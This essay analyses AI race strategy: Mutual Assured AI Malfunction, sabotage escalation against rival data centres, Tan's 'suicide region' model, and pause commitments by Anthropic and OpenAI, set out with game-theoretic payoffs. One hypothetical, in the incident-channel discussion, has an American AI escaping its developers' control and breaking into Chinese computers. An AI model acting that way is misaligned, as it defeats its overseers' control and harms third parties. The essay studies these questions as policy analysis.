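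A common compromise justifies having courts and prisons by deterrence but allows only the guilty to be punished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* notes that attempts to combine the two approaches have also been criticized, and that abolitionists reject every justification of punishment. Still, the compromise gives a clear answer in both hard cases. The court would have to release the drifter, however many fires his conviction would prevent, and the submarine crews could not fire on a city just because the threat had once been useful.

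## Threats to sabotage a rival state's AI projects

A state that loses a race to build superintelligence may be too weak afterwards to punish the winner. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang therefore expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished. They argue that fear of sabotage can deter both sides from racing to build superintelligence, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

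### The proposal

The United States and China are the main parties. Each is a challenger when it seeks a decisive lead in AI, and a defender when it threatens to sabotage the other's attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's project would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of its AI. A rival in control of a superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. If the rival lost control, the AI might endanger everyone.

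The clearest example in "Superintelligence Strategy" of a project worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. The paper imagines 10,000 copies of an AI, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

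The responses form an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI developers and may then secretly interfere with their training runs. If that isn't enough, it can openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, although Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

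They claim that the AI powers are already in this position because nobody can protect a large AI project. Data centres above ground are defenceless against hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. Keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

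States therefore don't need a treaty to create MAIM, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make it safer. Governments could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They could also build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals don't attack a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

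### Seven conditions for deterrence

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table summarizes his verdicts.

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| The challenger can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because it could get there in small steps |
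| The defender can tell when the challenger crosses the line | Probably not |
| The defender can communicate the line clearly | Not as the proposal stands |
| The defender is credibly able to respond | Probably only well enough to cause delay |
| The defender is credibly willing to respond | Uncertain, especially for open attacks |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Probably not, unless the defender also threatens targets unrelated to AI |
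| The challenger responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to him and to several other critics that September.

### What sabotage would have to achieve

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because sabotage is supposed to make the project fail. Under the denial formula, the challenger refrains if the chance of failure is above g / (g + e), where g is the gain from success and e is the loss from a failed attempt. Suppose the challenger would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 10 if someone stopped its project. The threshold is then 100/110, or about 91%. A challenger that expected an 80% chance of failure would still gain 12 on average by trying.

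The defender also has to notice the project before stopping it. If it has an 80% chance of noticing the project and then an 80% chance of stopping it, the project fails only 64% of the time. Both chances would have to be a little above 95% to deter the rival.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be nearly that reliable. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a version saved before the damage. If a cyberattack began to destroy chips, operators could turn off the power before it reached most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent, but Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. He admits that the sample is limited.

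If a successful project is worth 100 to the challenger and sabotage reduces that by 10, the challenger still gains 90 if the project later succeeds. Delay can matter more in a close race, because a state that loses a year may lose its lead to a rival six months behind. But if each side delays the other by a year, the gap between them stays the same.

A challenger that halts its own project may also lose almost as much as if the project were sabotaged, an argument Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. That would make e very small in the formula. If e is 1 instead of 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time.

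A defender could make up for unreliable sabotage by also threatening other targets, such as factories or power grids. If attacks on them raised the challenger's loss to 100, a 50% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, but they would turn it into deterrence by punishment and increase the risk of a wider war.

The defender has reason to attack at a much lower chance of success than it takes to deter the challenger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the defender would lose 100 if the challenger's project succeeded and 5 by attacking it covertly. Attacking is then worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of stopping the project. If the chance is above 5% but below the 91% needed to deter the challenger, the challenger builds and the defender attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues seem right that states would have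 strong reasons to sabotage each other's projects, but the prospect of sabotage wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from building.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if a state kept racing. Mild sabotage could show how far the defender was prepared to go and push the challenger towards less dangerous methods. The challenger would also have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. These are real advantages, but they fall far short of the original claim that states "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion."

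### Red lines that a rival can see

A company that hands a little more of its research to AI every month never takes an obviously forbidden step. Abecassis adds that a model trained for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research. Even its developers can't fully predict its abilities, and they can improve it after training. A foreign government has to judge both the company's gradual handover and the model's abilities from outside.

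Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AIs by themselves is a clear enough red line. They add that a red line can be inexact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify their positions in talks, and if talks failed, mild sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

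The power grid is a weak example because perhaps nobody wanted to attack it, and because a national blackout is much harder to hide than a research programme. The comparison with the law is better, but a court can question witnesses before it decides what was reasonable.

Sabotage can warn its target only if the target recognizes it as sabotage. A developer who mistakes it for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja also say MAIM works even when nobody can tell who was responsible for the sabotage. That is true of denial, since a challenger that expects to fail needn't care who will cause the failure.

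Inspections would make red lines easier to enforce, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the defender needs inspections to monitor a red line and must be able to monitor the line before it can make the threat. The defender could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he says this would be unprecedented, and states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

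Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warned that states might see too little of each other's progress and be caught off guard by a sudden advance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that MAIM would at least encourage openness. MAIM isn't the source of the problem, but poor information still makes its threats less effective. If the defender mistakenly attacked half of all harmless AI projects, and each attack reduced the challenger's payoff by 10, the challenger's expected payoff from refraining would be −5. To deter a real bid for superintelligence, sabotage would then have to succeed more than 95% of the time.

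Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which foreign governments could observe more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that openness could support earlier red lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. An earlier line seems better for deterrence, but a government would find it harder to justify attacking a chip factory than a project on the verge of superintelligence.

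### Whether a state would attack

A threat of sabotage can be a warning by Schelling's definition, because the defender may want to carry it out. Sabotage might still prevent the harm, whereas revenge after a nuclear war saves nobody. It is unclear whether the defender would see the danger as serious enough to justify the risk.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursive AI improvement could turn a short lead into an enormous one. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments would have the foresight to take aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies already spy and prepare cyberattacks. They expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction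 would have sounded absurd in 1930.

This is convincing for espionage and quiet sabotage but much less so for missile strikes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. But they think that if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a government might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba.

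Suppose a missile strike had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which would be a loss of 2,000 for the defender. The expected loss would be 100, so the strike wouldn't be worthwhile even if it was certain to prevent a loss of 100. A government that considered defeat by a superintelligence as bad as nuclear war would find the strike worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that states do attack projects they consider dangerous, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

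Even limited sabotage could escalate if the two sides disagreed about who had started the conflict. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. A government that believed its project was peaceful would probably see any sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

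### Why the response has to come first

A country with surviving missile submarines can wait until after a nuclear attack to retaliate, but it may not be able to wait until a rival has built superintelligence, because the rival might use it to disable the submarines. The defender therefore has to act before the rival finishes, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, whereas MAD depends on retaliation.

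This turns a failure of deterrence into a problem of prevention. The defender has to act before it sees what the challenger does with a superintelligence, so it must guess where the project is heading, and if it acts early, it may attack a harmless project. Abecassis fears that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Even then, if research was moving at ten times the usual speed, an intelligence service that took three months to notice would have missed what would normally be two and a half years of progress.

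A state that expects to lose its chance to respond also has a reason to act before that happens. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### The "Suicide Region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the size of a shared disaster deters nobody. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, its AGI is safe and it wins a prize V. Otherwise, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

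First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other state: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better if:

V > I / π

If I is 1 and π is 0.1, each state would rather go first whenever the prize is above 10, however terrible the disaster would be. But deploying gives a state a positive expected payoff only if:

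V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With D at 100, the prize would have to be above 910. If the prize is between 10 and 910, each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 1,810 while the lower limit stays at 10, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Tan assumes that a state that doesn't strike is safe, so waiting is worth 0. A first strike is then worthwhile only if the prize is above (I + (1 − π)D) / π, the same expression as before. With I at 1 and D at 100, the threshold is 910 if the strike has a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, but about 12 if it has a 90% chance. An AI that could find hidden submarines would therefore make a first strike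 much more tempting.

Tan assumes that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike, because a safe AGI would let the winner completely dominate the other state and an unsafe one would ruin both. But the loser might keep its nuclear weapons, and could then still threaten the winner. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

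The cancellation also depends on what happens when a state waits. In the nuclear case nobody strikes, while in the AGI race the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy only with probability p. Waiting would then cost p(1 − π)D on average, and going first would be better only if:

V > (I + (1 − p)(1 − π)D) / π

With π at 0.1, the threshold is 10 if the rival is certain to deploy, 100 if the chance of deployment is 90%, and 460 if it is 50%. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if the rival might hold back. Tan defends the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy on the grounds that the model begins with a race already under way. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from an unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. If MAIM made a rival less likely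 to deploy, it could help restore that restraint.

The race gets worse if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its AGI would have an 11% chance of being safe and its rival's only 10%. With D at 100, that one-point difference is worth 1, which offsets the cost of deploying, so the state would rather go first, however small the prize.

Tan suggests sharing the prize so that losing is less frightening. With π at 0.1, neither state would wait until the benefits outweighed the expected losses of both unless the loser received about 49.7% of the prize. Inspections would calm the early part of the race, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush to deploy its own unsafe AGI. Tan would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing. But for prize-sharing to work, the loser would have to believe that a winner with overwhelming power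 would still hand over the loser's share.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja had written that states cannot trust rivals on this point. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja didn't consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

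The promise is hard to believe because it concerns a future in which the United States might be far more powerful. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial by then. American intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the old ones came to like the idea of dominance.

Sinking costs doesn't help America show that it is peaceful. In the fence example, the keen gardener could prove his determination by spending 6 because he had more to protect than an ordinary neighbour. Here, the kind of state that a rival most needs to rule out has the most to gain. Suppose that reaching superintelligence without a war is worth 40 to a peaceful America and 100 to one that plans to dominate everyone else. The aggressive America would then spend any sum that the peaceful one would spend on reassurance.

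A forfeit could work if it was larger than the gain from breaking the promise. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so made the United States dominant, and foreign governments might then be unable to punish the country. Patell and Guest therefore consider having a third party hold American assets. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance, and an aggressive America might try to take them back by force.

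The United States could also try to make itself unable to break the promise by building AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Adversaries would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might contribute to research that made them possible.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is a system that would automatically destroy or lock valuable American assets if the United States struck first. It would be a milder doomsday machine directed at its owner, and a false alarm could trigger it too.

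Their more practical suggestions include giving Congress more control over the use of force and covert action, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. They don't expect any one measure to be enough. Some could backfire. For example, special rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that the United States was close to having them.

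Partial reassurance may still prevent a war, because an adversary will probably be unsure how much danger it is in. Suppose that China sees a 50% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy China's independence. The overall danger is 12.5%. If China would risk a preventive war only when the danger was above 10%, lowering the last of these chances to 35% would be enough, because the total would fall below 9%. (These figures are invented too.)

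This is the most persuasive part of their case. Reassurance might also be needed only until other countries caught up. But visible progress towards superintelligence would make the danger seem more real, and the United States would then have to offer much stronger guarantees.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China Daily reported on 21 September 2026 that China and the United States had discussed AI during trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). President Trump and President Xi met at the White House later that month. The White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*,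 2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings. Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

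A direct channel between rival governments could keep either from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI escaped its developers' control and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could warn Beijing before officials there assumed that the US government had ordered the break-in. The channel would be less useful after covert sabotage, because the state responsible would have to confess or lie.

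Shared testing methods could also help the governments describe dangerous abilities in the same terms, which they would need to do before agreeing on a red line. But none of the measures in Bessent's reported remarks limits what either country may build, lets inspectors into data centres or rules out sabotage. In September, Trump had also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, which is unlikely to reassure a government that fears what the United States would do with a decisive lead.

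## Pauses and commitments among AI developers

A company that thinks the race to build powerful AI is too dangerous can stop training new models, but if it stops alone, its rivals may take the lead. A conditional pause tries to avoid this. The company halts training, promises not to resume if its rivals also halt, and threatens to resume if they don't.

A company that has paused while its rivals keep training can credibly threaten to resume, because it is falling behind and will want to. By Schelling's definition, its threat is therefore a warning. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that even if the whole field stopped, there would be little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable.

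The promise is much harder to believe, because a company could take the lead by secretly carrying on after its rivals have stopped. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called the incentive to do this "enormous" and wrote that AI training is far easier to conceal than missile silos. Hahn's *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* quotes both remarks. In the fence dispute, by contrast, the threat was hard to believe.

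### Two pausing games

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race, without seeing what the other does. The table gives the first company's payoff and then its rival's. These numbers are invented too.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two AI developers deciding whether to pause or race can face a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer to pause together. Threatening to resume training if the other developer does won't help if neither can tell whether the other is still training.

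Now suppose that the rival has a probability p of detecting a secret training run. If it does, it resumes training, and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, while keeping the promise is worth 3. The company keeps its promise if:

p > 1/3

This is the usual threshold of the gain divided by the penalty, since cheating gains 1 and detection takes away 3.

A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating only if the rival finds out in time. If the cheat has built a lead that leaves it with a payoff of 2.5 after the rival resumes, the chance of detection has to be above two thirds. False alarms also make pausing less attractive. If an honest company has a 20% chance of a false accusation that ends the pause and leaves it with a payoff of 1, keeping the promise is worth only 2.6, and the required chance of catching a real cheat rises from one in three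 to 47%.

In the second game, racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2. A company that is sure its rival will pause now prefers to pause too, even if nobody is watching. If it expects the rival to race, it still prefers to race. Let x be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 3x, and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, so pausing is better if:

x > 1/2

Here the company needs confidence that its rival will pause more than it needs a way to catch the rival cheating. That confidence is harder to get when there are more rivals. If there are four rivals, and even one that keeps racing would completely spoil the pause, each has to be about 84% likely to pause, assuming they decide independently.

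Which game the companies are in depends on how dangerous they think racing is. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Suppose any racing, by one company or both, has a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone at −10, and the payoffs without a disaster are those in the table. Racing alone is then worth −3 and racing together −4.5. Pausing alone is worth −5, because the disaster would hit the company that paused too. With these numbers, a company does better on average by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 8% likely to pause.

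So a company that took Christiano's estimate seriously would need very little trust in its rivals. But a company that expects its own AI to be safe is still in the first game, and a worried company has to consider that its rivals may not be worried.

### What the companies have committed to

A company's statement, like a government's, can tie its hands, sink a cost or do neither. A statement that does neither is mere talk, which the company can make freely and abandon with little consequence. The table sorts the main commitments of 2026 by type.

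| Step | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | A loosely tied hand | Breaking it would hurt the company's reputation, but the company could rewrite it |
| Anthropic's call in June for the option of a worldwide pause | Talk | It gave up nothing |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | Sunk cost | It lost training time |
| Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | A partly tied hand | Outsiders could report a broken promise |
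| Anthropic's six-week delay in November | Sunk cost | It lost training time |
| Anthropic's statement that it would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely | Talk | Outsiders can't check what it believes |

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. It replaced its pledge to pause with one that depends on having a significant lead over its competitors. The change is easy to defend in either game, since a company that pauses alone gets 0. But it also shows how little the original pledge had bound Anthropic, which had made the promise to itself, like the house buyer who makes a bet with his brother.

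The June report seems to have bound the company even less. Hahn writes that the report acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but did not supply them. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, describes it as a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company would probably never use. That description of the commitment is fair, though the report has some value because it states what a real commitment would require.

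OpenAI made a real sacrifice in September when it paused training of its most capable models after incidents involving its own AI agents. But it made resuming depend on its own safeguards rather than on what its rivals did, so the pause neither rewarded rivals for stopping nor threatened them for carrying on. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that by the second half of November OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

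On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The delay did not follow an incident. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company also barred each new model from helping to research more capable successors for its first 14 days. It moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

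A six-week delay may be a serious loss. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plans, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But accepting even a serious loss doesn't prove that Anthropic puts safety first. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month and was under pressure over safety, so it might have accepted the delay even if it cared mainly about its image.

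Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says that Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day. But one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what the delay cost. The report also notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they aimed to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it.

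In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer.

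An answer to that last question would be useful, even though it would only be talk. In the second game, a company that would pause if its rival did may race because it doesn't know that the rival would pause too. If Anthropic would refuse even a pause that everyone joined, its rivals have nothing to gain by offering one.

### The November 2026 dispute

People who agree that the AI race is dangerous disagree about whether a company should stop when its rivals won't. The writer Scott Alexander started an argument about this with an essay against what he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, which Zvi quotes, supporters of SURA think companies that take the dangers of AI seriously are morally obliged to stop, and that their employees should quit, whatever they expect rivals to do. They also want governments to restrict AI regardless of what they expect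 rivals to do.

Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one that the most careful companies agree among themselves. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of an opponent who keeps attacking a one-sided pause when the supporter is proposing a mutual one. The supporter also points out that existing chatbots could keep running, since a pause would apply only to training new AIs.

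If no agreement is possible, Alexander would want the careful companies to follow a fallback he calls Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes the plan. The careful companies would widen their lead, then pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent. They would use the lead to make one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

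Persuading careful companies and employees to stop could ruin this plan without slowing anyone else. Alexander compares it to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. A company could stop training for a limited time, invite others to join, and resume if they didn't. During the pause, it could move its researchers to alignment or to improving its products, so it wouldn't have to lose them. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company.

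The difference between the two versions can be large. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25% if a careful company stays in the race, 30% if it leaves for good and 5% if everyone pauses. (Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, but the other figures are invented.) Leaving reduces the danger only if it has more than a 20% chance of bringing about a mutual pause. Now suppose the company stops for a few months and, if nobody joins it, resumes with a smaller lead, so that the chance of disaster is 26%. Stopping then reduces the danger if it has more than about a 5% chance of bringing about a mutual pause.

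If the real chance of success were one in ten, Alexander would therefore be right to oppose a permanent halt and Irving would be right to support a temporary one. Nobody knows the real chance. The calculation also assumes the company could recover most of its position after a failed pause, which would be harder if its rivals were using AI to speed up their research.

Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one. A company that has made a conditional promise must decide whether its rivals have done enough to deserve a pause in return. The evidence will be ambiguous and depend on guesses about strategy, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence. For example, if a rival halted its largest training runs but continued small experiments that improve its methods, its staff would probably call that a pause,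 but its competitors might not.

A pause of fixed length avoids this problem, because everyone knows when it will end. But it also gives rivals less reason to respond, since the company will resume regardless of what they do. The ambiguity that Irving describes is hard to remove without losing some of the incentive.

Zvi accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from some form of Plan C. He disagrees about the effect of smaller steps. He argues that one more resignation doesn't necessarily do harm, even if Plan C would fail without any careful people. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help with both plans, and rejects the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous AI anyway.

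Vitalik's more basic objection is that Plan C amounts in practice to the crude case for winning the race, because in both, the "good guys" should build dangerous AI before anyone worse does. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way.

Plan C has a serious problem as general advice, because every company can consider itself the careful one. If they all follow the plan, they all race, and each gets 1 instead of 3. Vitalik's principle is less helpful to a company that has tried to arrange a mutual pause and failed. Alexander replied that he still wants the mutual pause first, and that failing to get it is no reason to press the better side to surrender.

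Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes that answer and offers different comparisons. In one, the Mexican government discovers that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens is also arming, and plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it foiled the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

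The comparisons differ mainly in whether anyone can stop the race. The government in Pace's comparison can arrest both militias, whereas nobody can disarm every nuclear power at once. Pace's case is therefore strongest when some authority could make all the companies stop. Without such an authority, Alexander's fear of leaving the race to the least careful companies is harder to dismiss, although Irving's limited pause would still be worth trying.

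### What outside enforcement could add

Independent evaluators could make secret training harder. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside experts ongoing access like that of its employees. The experts would examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the idea, and OpenAI followed.

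In the first game, evaluators would make pausing worthwhile if they raised the chance of timely detection from 20% to 40%. They might not have to be very good, but they would need access to the right information. Zvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't inspect some projects can't easily rule out that one of them is a secret training run.

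Evaluators also have to be independent enough for rivals to trust their reports. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would select them, and warns that American antitrust law may prevent large companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Companies might therefore need a government's permission before making each other the promise that the first game requires.

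A shared measure of progress could reduce the ambiguity that worries Irving. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested one candidate, the perplexity of its base models, which is roughly how badly they predict the next piece of text. If evaluators could measure this on the same texts at every company, they could compare numbers instead of rival definitions of a pause. However, a company could still make its models more capable by other means.

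#### Laws and limits on chips

A law could bind every company in a country at once, so that none had to pause first and hope that the others followed. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more capable one. He would also let regulators block training or deployment when a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities.

His support for a law binds no one until a legislature passes it, and American legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders has told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that he and his colleagues will act if the companies don't pause, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing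 AI*. This threat is compellence, and its credibility depends on whether Sanders can find the votes to pass a law and to override a possible veto.

Some critics want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Others distrust the regulator. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that the biggest companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. These concerns are a reason to limit officials' powers and let courts review their decisions, but they don't solve the problem the rules are meant to address.

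Governments could also restrict the chips that companies need for large training runs. This is mostly deterrence by denial. Suppose a chip shortage lowers the value of successful cheating in the first game from 4 to 3.5. Cheating is then worth 3.5 − 2.5p, so the company keeps its promise if the chance of detection is above 20%, compared with 33% before. If the shortage lowered the value of successful cheating below 3, the company would pause even if nobody could detect cheating.

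Companies already own enormous numbers of chips. If a pause lets them keep running chatbots, as Alexander's dialogue suggests, they will keep many of those chips and could secretly use some for training. A cap on new chips would therefore limit how fast secret training could grow but wouldn't prevent it from starting. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed banning related exports and the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States. Amodei instead supports three narrower bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as part of his answer to the worry that China would overtake a more cautious America.

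#### Fines

A fine adds to what a cheat loses when someone catches it. If the fine is worth F in the first game, a detected cheat gets 1 − F, and the company keeps its promise when:

p > 1 / (3 + F)

A fine of 2 lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%, and a fine of 7 lowers it to 10%. Unlike the threat to resume training, a fine doesn't require the rival to abandon the pause, so one company's cheating doesn't have to make everyone resume racing.

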